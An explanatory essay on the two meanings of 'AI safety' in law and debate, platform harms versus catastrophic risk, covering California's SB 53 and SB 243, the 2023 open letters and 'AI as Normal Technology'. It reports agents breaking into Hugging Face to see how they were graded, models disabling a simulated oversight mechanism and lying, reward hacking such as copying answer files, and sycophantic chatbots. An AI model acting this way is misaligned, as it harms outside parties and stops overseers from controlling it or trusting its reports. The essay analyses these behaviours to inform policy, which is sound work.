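# What "safety" means in AI regulation: privacy and platform harms versus catastrophic risk

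## What does "safety" mean to the two sides?

Lawmakers use the phrase "AI safety" for rules meant to prevent either of two kinds of harm from artificial intelligence. The first is familiar from social media and includes lost privacy, manipulation, compulsive use, and damage to children. The second is rarer and far larger in scale, and includes AI systems that nobody can stop and attacks that kill many people.

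California enacted a law of each kind in the autumn of 2025, two weeks apart. On 29 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which is meant to prevent people from using powerful AI models for acts such as building a bioweapon or shutting down a bank system, according to AP's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025). Newsom called it "first-in-the-nation frontier AI safety legislation" in the California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). On 13 October he signed SB 243, which governs companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as they might to a friend. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an operator must have a protocol for keeping suicide and self-harm content out of conversations. If it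 knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours during long conversations to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. *Gov. Newsom signs AI safety bill aimed at protecting children from chatbots* (Wong and Christopher, 2025), in the Los Angeles Times, also called SB 243 an AI safety bill.

The two laws share the "safety" label but have little else in common. SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* summarizes as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. SB 243 has no such threshold, so one person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Officials nonetheless mix the two vocabularies. The governor's staff described SB 53, which covers risks such as bioweapons, as a measure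 "to enhance online safety", a phrase people usually use when talking about children on the internet.

A year later, "safety" was still used in both senses. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary scheme for independent assessment of AI systems. In his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, spoke of "real threats to humanity". The next day Newsom signed a law on children and chatbots named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Lecher's (2026) *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* reports that it came in a package of 13 bills, together with a law against features such as infinite scroll for social media users under 16. New York followed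 in October with its own chatbot law, which Governor Kathy Hochul presented as building on an earlier one against addictive feeds (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

### Where the two senses come from

In the platform-harm framing, AI safety is mainly about privacy, manipulation, discrimination and harm to users, which are seen as a continuation of the problems of social media. In the catastrophic-risk framing, which has different origins, it is mainly about rare but very large harms from advanced AI.

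The platform-harm framing grew out of several older kinds of work. Data protection law limits what organisations may do with information about people, and consumer protection law holds sellers responsible for deceptive or dangerous products. "Trust and safety" teams at online platforms write and enforce the rules on abuse, fraud and harmful posts. Researchers on algorithmic fairness test whether automated decisions about loans, jobs or policing go worse for some groups than for others. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, says that academic researchers first defined the scope of the problem of safe algorithmic systems, and that the companies' trust and safety teams built on their work.

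Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads the Blueprint as following conventional safety science, which aims to keep risk below an acceptable level while a technology runs under standard operating conditions. The remedies are narrow use of data, independent audits and attention to discrimination. Harm can occur without anyone breaking into the system or losing control of it, as when a hiring algorithm marks down women during normal use.

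Worry about catastrophe is about as old as AI research. Wang traces it to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), who warned in 1960 that the "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines grew more capable. The people who share this worry today come largely from the "rationality" and effective altruism communities. Effective altruism tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (Thorburn and colleagues, 2023) compares this background with that of the fairness researchers, many of whom come from critical theory and the social study of science. The two groups had seldom met, and their manners differed. People worried about catastrophe went to ethics conferences and bluntly asked the researchers there why they dismissed the risk of rogue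 systems, and the researchers felt interrogated.

Four terms from this second tradition now turn up in legislation and in arguments about it.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose a company that wants a working program asks an AI agent to make the program pass its tests. An agent that deletes the failing tests follows the wording of the request but not the company's intention, so it is misaligned in a small and harmless way.

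*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. One example would be an agent that had copied itself to computers beyond its developer's reach and kept working there after the developer ordered it to stop. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) sets out the argument that misalignment could lead to this. Whatever final goal a capable system has, it is more likely to reach that goal if it stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps anyone from changing the goal. So a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, and to hide this until it was strong enough to win. Häggström grants that nobody has proved the argument as one proves a theorem, but he thinks it has withstood more than a decade of criticism.

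*Misuse* can occur without a misaligned system. A model that helps someone make a pathogen is doing exactly what its user asked. The user's intentions conflict with the developer's, so a model that obeyed the user better would be more dangerous.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in the spring of 2023. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers often go by how much computation a developer used in training. SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than a set amount of computation (Tjan, 2025, *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*). The threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations.

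Writers on the subject used to call the two sets of concerns "near-term" and "long-term". Häggström proposes dropping those words because the most respected forecast in 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had shrunk to less than ten years. Thorburn and colleagues also object that "near-term" makes people who study discrimination sound short-sighted, though discrimination will be around for as long as anyone can foresee. They think the real difference is that one group expects someone to eventually build autonomous agents that people cannot control, if the technology keeps developing, while the other gives this a negligible chance for the foreseeable future.

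### The quarrel of 2023

That difference of opinion became a public quarrel in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and said that unelected technology leaders must not make that decision. It also asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs, and its proposals included watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes. The first work cited in its notes was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

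Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) did not welcome the letter's citation of their paper, and within days they replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with the letter's proposal on watermarks but objected that it directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, flooding the world with synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands. They argued that talk of machine minds also shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. They wanted rules that force companies to document their training data and to answer for what their systems produce. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some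 of us don't have."

Their claim that the letter addressed *none* of the ongoing harms is slightly overstated, because the letter discusses propaganda and watermarks. The claim is fair about labour and data, which the letter doesn't discuss.

A much shorter statement followed on 30 May. In one sentence, its signatories urged the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 names beyond the most prominent ones. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people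 found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. Their press release added that it was crucial to deal with harms already under way, but the statement itself did not mention them.

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, argued in a speech in London on 1 November 2023 that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk" (Harris (2023), *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She spoke the day before she joined the British government's AI safety summit. She first granted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons were profound threats that demanded global action. Then she described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit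 photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

Harris used "existential" differently from the literature on extinction, where an existential risk threatens humanity as a whole and no number of wrongful arrests would qualify. Her argument depended on this change in meaning, because a count of deaths leaves out how completely a harm can ruin one person's life. Wang reads her question as a challenge to say whom safety is for. Harris said governments must do both kinds of work, so her speech doesn't help an official who has to choose between them.

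### A broad word or a narrow one

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) have since turned Harris's position into a definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, regardless of how large those harms are or when they occur. They compare this "Safety Conception" with two narrower ones. Under the "Catastrophic Conception", the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. Under the "Engineering Conception", it is a branch of safety engineering and uses only that discipline's methods. They judge each definition by whether it explains why the field's central projects belong together and whether adopting it would help reduce harm.

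There is a strong case for a definition of safety that includes harms short of catastrophe. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and the same methods apply whether the harm is large or small. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text. A definition that required a link to catastrophe would exclude much of what safety researchers do. California's chatbot laws treat a chatbot that gives a suicidal teenager tips on methods as a child-protection problem, but this is also an alignment failure, since the chatbot is presumably not doing what its developer intended.

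Their answer to the second question is weaker. They imagine a research community that uses the broad definition and ranks projects by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and they find that it would prevent more harm than a community that excluded some projects from the start. The setup nearly guarantees that result. It doesn't show that a real agency or funder with a broad remit would choose so well, and people who want a narrow definition doubt that one would.

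Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for many years, told Albergotti that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and need different names. He guessed that critics of work on extinction risk were stretching the meaning of every term for it in order to kill it. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, asked only that people name the specific thing they are worried about, such as deepfakes. Others feared that if one phrase covers both bioweapons and content moderation, a party that is angry about moderation might turn against the work on bioweapons. Albergotti agreed, and made a comparison with the US agency for workplace safety, which protects workers from physical injury. He argued that it would do that job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions.

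Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate part of this. They reply that under their definition, work on catastrophe loses only its automatic priority and will still come first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it will not come first. The dispute over the word thus depends on a dispute over facts. How much harm such work can be expected to prevent depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and the two sides disagree very widely about that likelihood. The reply also does not address the worry about political association.

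The two sides disagree about what "safety" meant in the past. Nelson told Albergotti that the word had always had a broad meaning, which the British government was trying to narrow. Albergotti recalled that for most of the previous decade only a small group used the phrase "AI safety", to refer to catastrophic risk. An influential 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and others does not fit either account very well. Its subject, as quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, was "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design. That description sets no minimum size of harm and does not specifically mention bias.

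The broad definition keeps the victims of present-day systems, and the people who study them, involved when governments discuss safety. It also makes it harder for a company to advertise its concern about distant catastrophe while resisting rules on the products it sells now. But it makes the word "safe" very imprecise on its own. Wang points out that a model could satisfy SB 1047, the catastrophe bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and fail the standards of the AI Bill of Rights, or the reverse. Some of the platform-harm tradition's concerns are also hard to describe as harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves place questions of power and legitimacy largely outside AI safety. Someone who objects that an employer has no right to watch her all day is raising such a question, even if the watching never harms her.

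A narrow definition of "safety" gives engineers and legislators something they can test for, and keeps a small field out of other people's political fights. But as Thorburn and colleagues observe, reserving the word for extinction implies that discrimination by a machine is not a safety matter for the person who suffers it. Legislators can avoid some of this problem by defining more specific terms, as California's did with "companion chatbot" in one law and "catastrophic risk" in the other. Agencies with a general mandate have less room to do this. Albergotti found that the remit of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023, ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

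### The view that both concerns are overstated

Some people reject both framings. Albergotti is close to this position. He wrote in March 2024 that AI is automation, which has always had large effects on society. He was describing the software of that time and allowed that truly intelligent software might arrive one day, so anyone who holds his view now needs to show that it also applies to today's much more capable systems. Accelerationists are more combative. They believe that AI should advance as fast as possible and that regulation mostly gets in the way. Häggström calls accelerationism a third pole and says we can't fully understand the tension between the other two without it.

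Some people who seem to belong in this camp do not. Gebru and colleagues think the talk of digital minds is hype, but they want more regulation of AI companies. Opponents of a particular bill may accept the danger but dislike the remedy. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813, arguing that a separate Californian auditing regime would add to a patchwork of standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto the social media bill that he signed alongside the chatbot law. It called the bill "well-intentioned" but objected that its definition of an addictive feature was broad enough to amount to a full ban for everyone under 16.

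## Is advanced AI a new kind of risk, or the social media problem again?

Lawmakers can mostly extend their existing rules for consumer products, personal data and online platforms if AI does harm in the way social media did. But if the most capable systems can do harm in ways that no social media feed could, those rules leave a gap even if governments enforce them well. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) frames the choice as the question "Is artificial intelligence normal?"

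### The case for continuity

Part of the case for treating advanced AI as the social media problem again is about who builds it and how they make money. Google and Meta, which run some of the world's largest recommendation feeds, also train general-purpose AI models. The products also work in similar ways, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) sets out step by step. A feed records a user's clicks, follows and time spent on each post, estimates what will hold her interest, and reorders what she sees. A chatbot takes in her requests, her corrections and what she confides, infers what she believes and wants, and words its next answer accordingly. A law about what companies may infer from personal data would apply to both. But the overlap is partial. OpenAI and Anthropic began as AI laboratories, not social networks, and an agent that writes software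 for a bank isn't competing for anyone's attention.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case that AI is continuous with earlier technologies in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". Their central premise is that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, rather than when companies develop it. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and the large gains in factory productivity, because owners had to redesign whole factories to benefit from electric power. Self-driving cars have taken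 over two decades because developers could not safely let them learn from mistakes on the road. If AI spreads like this, regulators, courts and employers will have many chances to step in.

Their next premise concerns systems with the wrong goal. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the resources that people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. They argue that organisations give important work only to systems that have done well at less important work, so a system that took orders too literally would fail long before it was given important work. They regard deception, where a system behaves well in tests and badly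 later, as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help catch it.

They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the matter. Uncertainty about nuclear war is different because it comes from how unpredictable events are, and more observation is unlikely to resolve it.

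The last premise is that the remedies already exist. In garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and aviation, companies competed by neglecting safety, which harmed other people, until regulation made the companies responsible for the harm. Computer security has "least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its task requires, and engineers have long used audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor think defences of this kind also work better against misuse than training a model to refuse. A model cannot distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from a request for one meant for fraud, but an email filter can catch the fraudulent email when it arrives.

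Social media is an awkward case for the premise of "AI as Normal Technology", as the paper acknowledges. The market did not make feeds serve the public, and regulators were slow. The paper attributes this failure partly to the difficulty of proving cause. Investigators can usually trace the fault when a vehicle fails, but researchers still dispute what feeds do to people. The paper expects some uses of AI to be like transport and others like social media, so seeing AI as a continuation of past technology isn't reassuring. If AI is normal, it argues, then discrimination, job losses, inequality and surveillance become far more important than catastrophe, because they come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, points out that this argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

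AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decisions, also wants attention on present harms, but argues from rights. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain that many people discuss superintelligence as if it were bound to arrive, so nobody asks whether to build it or who should decide. They also object to the argument that even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the generations that might otherwise live, outweighs any present injustice. They say the 1% comes from polling experts about something that has never happened, and that on a rights-based view a gain elsewhere cannot cancel a violation of someone's basic rights. They add that civilisation could also collapse if rights violations weakened democracy until governments could no longer cooperate against serious threats. They find this about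 as plausible as collapse through misaligned AI, and think it gets far less attention.

Criticizing the arithmetic is a good way to challenge longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should dominate decisions now. It doesn't weaken the case of someone who expects a disaster within twenty years, because the people alive today are reason enough to prevent it. California's SB 53, with its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, doesn't rely on future generations either. AlgorithmWatch itself takes long-term risks seriously and wants strong guardrails against them.

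### What the authors of "AI as Normal Technology" have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They noted that "AI psychosis", in which people lose touch with reality during long conversations with a flattering chatbot, had surprised most observers. They also acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI systems began improving themselves.

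In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate AI, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

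This weakens the deployment premise a good deal. The paperclip robot example is reassuring because the robot fails a low-stakes test and its owner switches it off. But the OpenAI agents harmed an outside company while they were being tested.

Kapoor and Narayanan keep the rest of the framework, including what they call the continuity hypothesis. They point out that agents misbehaved in public view while still far from able to do serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and that the public reacted fiercely. They treat the break-in as mainly a security failure. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and would rather put extra money into control than into alignment, because control limits what an agent can do whatever its goals. In 2025 they described control as fairly easy, but they no longer do. They say known methods would have prevented the break-in, but more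 capable agents will need better ones. They now agree with people who worry about catastrophe that governments and companies urgently need to act.

### The case for distinctness

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the main official statement of the evidence, and more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide it. Its contributors come from more than one camp and include Narayanan, as a senior adviser, and Kapoor, as a member of the writing group. The first edition covered bias and privacy, but this one leaves them out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. It uses the term "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". For that to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to the outside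 world to succeed.

The case for a new kind of risk starts with agents' ability to act. A social media feed arranges posts and leaves a person to decide what to do about them, whereas an agent can run code, spend money and open accounts without waiting for anyone to believe or click on something. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal its trainers had not intended, and its behavior in training had not revealed the difference. In another experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when confronted.

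Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time could not yet cause a loss of control. They also reported that the length of tasks agents could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their evidence ends in December 2025, so the judgement is a year old, and even sceptics say they underestimated the field's pace.

An AI agent can cause harm without having many users. A feed that makes each user slightly angrier can affect an election only if millions of people use it, so regulators have time to notice. A single agent with access to a power grid or a bank's payment system could do great damage on its first day, or even before release, when only its developers are using it. Consumer law barely applies at that stage because there are no consumers yet.

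Some of the damage might be impossible to undo or to pay for. Liability law depends on somebody surviving to sue and the defendant being able to pay. Some steps are irreversible even without a disaster. For example, nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once a developer publishes them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) centers on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". In the impossible cases, people might survive but be stuck indefinitely in a worse world.

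Most important, there might be no second attempt. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as a leading advocate of this view. Ord holds that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", the point at which humanity failed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2002 that the makers of the first superintelligent system might by mistake "give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind". If they are right, Narayanan and Kapoor's history of regulation is much less comforting. People learned to make steamboats safe because boilers exploded, but that method works only when failures are survivable, as they were for steamboats, where there were always other boats and passengers left to benefit.

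The four premises do not have equal support. The July 2026 break-in shows that agents can act without permission and do harm before release, but nothing so far shows damage beyond repair. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts that summer's incidents at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control, which covers isolated or sporadic behaviour. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines Level 5 as the point where corrective measures no longer work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes another scheme that separates how severe an event is from how hard it is to stop. A severe event that people can still interrupt counts as "bounded" loss of control. The fourth premise is about "strict" loss of control, which requires an event to be both severe and persistent.

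Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make the more basic complaint that even writers who discuss loss of control at length don't first define control. The definition matters in court and in legislation. OpenAI's engineers could still switch their agents off in July, so by one reasonable definition they never lost control.

Deciding whether AI is normal also doesn't settle what to do about it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that gradual effects at first don't show that a technology is normal. Yet its author suspects that their policies may be right *because* AI is abnormal, since defenders then have even less room to slow down while attackers speed up.

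### Feeds as an early alignment failure

Some researchers think the two sides are describing one problem at different stages. A recommender system, the software behind a feed, predicts what a user will click on or watch and shows her more of it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people reply to posts out of anger and watch addictive videos out of temptation, so engagement is only weak evidence of what they value. By the definition already given, a feed that optimizes for engagement is misaligned with its users. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) explicitly treats recommender design as a case of the alignment problem. *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (2022) gives the example of people who wanted to improve their mental health but used feeds designed to keep them scrolling, which made their mental health worse.

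If this is right, AI has already been trained on a poor measure at large scale, and both camps can learn from the results. Companies noticed the problem slowly because their systems were doing well by that measure. But the error could also be corrected. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a feed on which some users would get much more from niche material than from popular material. A feed that only maximises engagement explores too little to reveal this. A more varied feed made users substantially better off and reduced engagement by between 0.011% and 10.6%, depending on the setting. In a toy simulation in Carvalho's *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022), systems that maximised engagement generally, but not always, did worse for their simulated society than aligned ones.

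The analogy has two difficulties. First, real feeds are less crude than the ones in these models. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), some of whose authors work on large commercial systems, reports that companies use many signals besides engagement. Second, the two problems can differ in whether anyone intended the outcome. If a company wants people to scroll for longer and its feed makes them do so, the feed has done what the company intended. The conflict of interest is between the company and its users, and a regulator can deal with it by changing what the company gains or loses. An agent that breaks into a server may be doing something that nobody intended, including its developer. A fine gives the developer a reason to prevent this, but not a method for doing so.

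### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh connects the two concerns differently. In the usual picture of catastrophe, which she calls "decisive", an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller AI-driven harms, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs, interact over years and weaken the institutions that people rely on in a crisis. Under this hypothesis, a modest shock that a healthy society would have withstood then sets off failures that spread from one system to the next until recovery is impossible.

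This makes it harder to separate the two agendas by the size of the harms they address. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that Timnit Gebru's concerns, unlike his own, were not "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, he could be wrong even if each harm Gebru studies is small compared with extinction. Kasirzadeh does not try to estimate the threshold for collapse, and without an estimate a government can't tell how close it is. The hypothesis also requires harm to build up faster than societies repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor say their own shift of emphasis roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction, but they think accumulated harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential.

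Li and colleagues argue that harm can also accumulate through everyday use, even without a collapse. They imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is kind, plausible and within the rules, and a reviewer who read any one of them would approve it. Over weeks, though, the chatbot keeps endorsing her interpretation, adapts to the explanations she accepts, and makes alternatives harder for her to consider. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the way people working on safety focus on vivid catastrophes and single bad outputs, and underestimate harm that depends on the history of interactions.

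They suspect that a chatbot's feedback loop is tighter than a feed's. A feed mostly selects things other people made, whereas a chatbot can write a new answer to the user's latest objection. Users tell a chatbot their reasons as well as showing it their habits. It may remember earlier sessions and use what it learned about a user's marriage when advising her about her job. They present this as a hypothesis and say that the comparison with social media does not prove harm. The comparison does justify a different kind of test. A developer that wants to sell a long-term companion should have evidence about long-term use.

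### A feed, a chatbot and an agent

Suppose a student, Ana, wants to pass a statistics course and uses three AI systems while she studies. One company trained her video feed to increase watch time. Another trained her chatbot on approval, by asking people which of two answers they preferred and adjusting the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. A third trained her coding agent on test scores, rewarding it whenever its program passed a set of automatic checks.

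In each case there is something Ana wants, which one can call V, and something the company can measure, R. The relation between them is

R = V + G,

where G is whatever raises the measurement without helping Ana. Training pushes R up, whatever the mix. At first the easiest way to raise R is usually to do the job better, so V rises too. When that gets hard, raising G becomes cheaper, and R can go on rising while V falls. Suppose an honest program scores 90 and is worth 90 to Ana (V = 90, G = 0). Another program merely copies the expected answers, scores 100 and is worth nothing to her (V = 0, G = 100). A training process that has only the scores to go on will reinforce the copying.

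For the feed, G is the forty minutes Ana spends on videos about people failing exams, after which she is too anxious to study. For the chatbot, G is the good rating she gives when it calls her mistaken proof elegant. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment that found this effect, in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. For the agent, G is the points it gains by copying the answer file it finds on the university's server. Researchers call this reward hacking, and early evidence suggests that more capable systems do it more.

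Nobody at the three companies wanted these outcomes, and in all three cases the company's own figures looked good. But the feed can affect Ana's exam only if she keeps watching, and the chatbot only if she believes its praise. The agent can affect it without any further action from her, and it has also involved the university, which never agreed to use it.

| | Feed trained on watch time | Chatbot trained on approval | Agent trained on a test score |
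|---|---|---|---|
| Can people reverse the damage? | The company can change the ranking quickly. Users may not get back lost time or health. | The company can withdraw a bad update. Users' beliefs and friendships may not recover. | The owner can cut off access, but stolen data stays stolen. A copy running elsewhere might be beyond reach. |
| How many users does harm need? | One for a personal tragedy, millions for an effect on society | One for a personal tragedy, millions for an effect on society | One, or none if the harm happens in testing |
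| Who is liable? | The platform, if a victim can prove the cause | The operator, in places with laws like California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | Often unclear, especially when several agents interact |
| Does correction afterwards work? | Yes, if the company will accept less engagement | Yes, once someone notices the pattern | Yes, as long as people can still stop the agent |

Reversibility favours the catastrophic-risk framing less than its supporters tend to assume, because a feed or a chatbot can also lead to irreversible harm, such as a teenager's suicide. Agents differ in that their failure could, in principle, take away people's ability to correct them, while the owner of a harmful feed keeps full power to change it. Whether Ana's agent could get that far depends on what people let it reach. Bengio and colleagues list as factors the importance of the systems an agent deals with,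 its channels to the outside world, and its permissions. Someone has to grant this access, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan put so much weight on control.

### What sceptics of both framings can say

A sceptic might accept the table but question how often these harms occur. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the research on harm from social media as inconclusive and contested. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no change for the rest. They also cite a four-week experiment that assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation and found no significant effect on the outcomes it measured. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. Other studies found that AI companions temporarily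 reduced loneliness. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the surge in AI election manipulation that many people predicted had not happened by September 2025.

Sceptics can say that AI has never caused a catastrophe. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) classes sweeping forecasts about human-level AI as "speculative non-fiction" that treats the technology like a philosopher's stone. Kapoor and Narayanan report that many security practitioners saw nothing new in the July break-in, only a company that had skipped elementary precautions. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides more important issues. Archer and Suhendra also object to the word in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), though they think AI systems still pose risks.

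The sceptic is right that both camps have an excuse for missing evidence. One says that accumulative harm is hard to see, and the other that a decisive catastrophe will be visible only when it is too late. Li and colleagues are right that the difficulty of measuring gradual harm is not evidence that it is absent, but that difficulty is not evidence of harm either. Regulating too early is also risky because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, it can entrench measures that don't work.

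Still, four weeks is a short time to look for an effect that is supposed to take years. Negligence helps explain the break-in, but it is a poor reason to be calm about agents, because careless companies are common and the agents they use are getting more capable.

### Which premises are about facts

Several of the disagreements are about facts, even where the facts are hard to get. They include whether most harm arises after deployment, whether companies can contain agents as the agents improve, whether small harms from everyday use add up or fade, and whether AI systems that improve themselves would escape the limits that slowed earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted in 2025 that evidence would ever bring the two camps together, but evidence has since changed their own minds on some of these points.

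Other premises are about values, and no experiment will settle them. People disagree on how much the interests of future generations should count, whether preventing a large harm can justify violating someone's rights, and how sure a government must be before it restricts what people may build. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who thinks the danger is real may answer that the people who would be harmed never agreed to the risk. Even calling an AI system "misaligned" requires a value judgement, since someone has to decide whether the standard is the user's intentions, the company's or the public's.

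The most important factual question is whether there will be warning before a serious failure. Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis implies that there will be, because weaker agents will fail in smaller and more obvious ways first. Those who argue that advanced AI is a distinct kind of risk assume that there may not be. The break-in of July 2026 fits the continuity hypothesis, since the agents were clumsy and investigators could reconstruct what they did. But many safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which could make the next failure harder to detect.

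## What harm has AI done so far, and of which kind?

By December 2026, people had gone to court over harms from AI that included both the deaths of chatbot users and a computer break-in that no person had ordered. The deaths resemble the harms of social media, while the break-in resembles, on a small scale, what people worried about losing control of AI have predicted. Most of the claims below about the deaths are allegations, whereas outside investigators have examined the break-in closely.

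### Deaths of chatbot users

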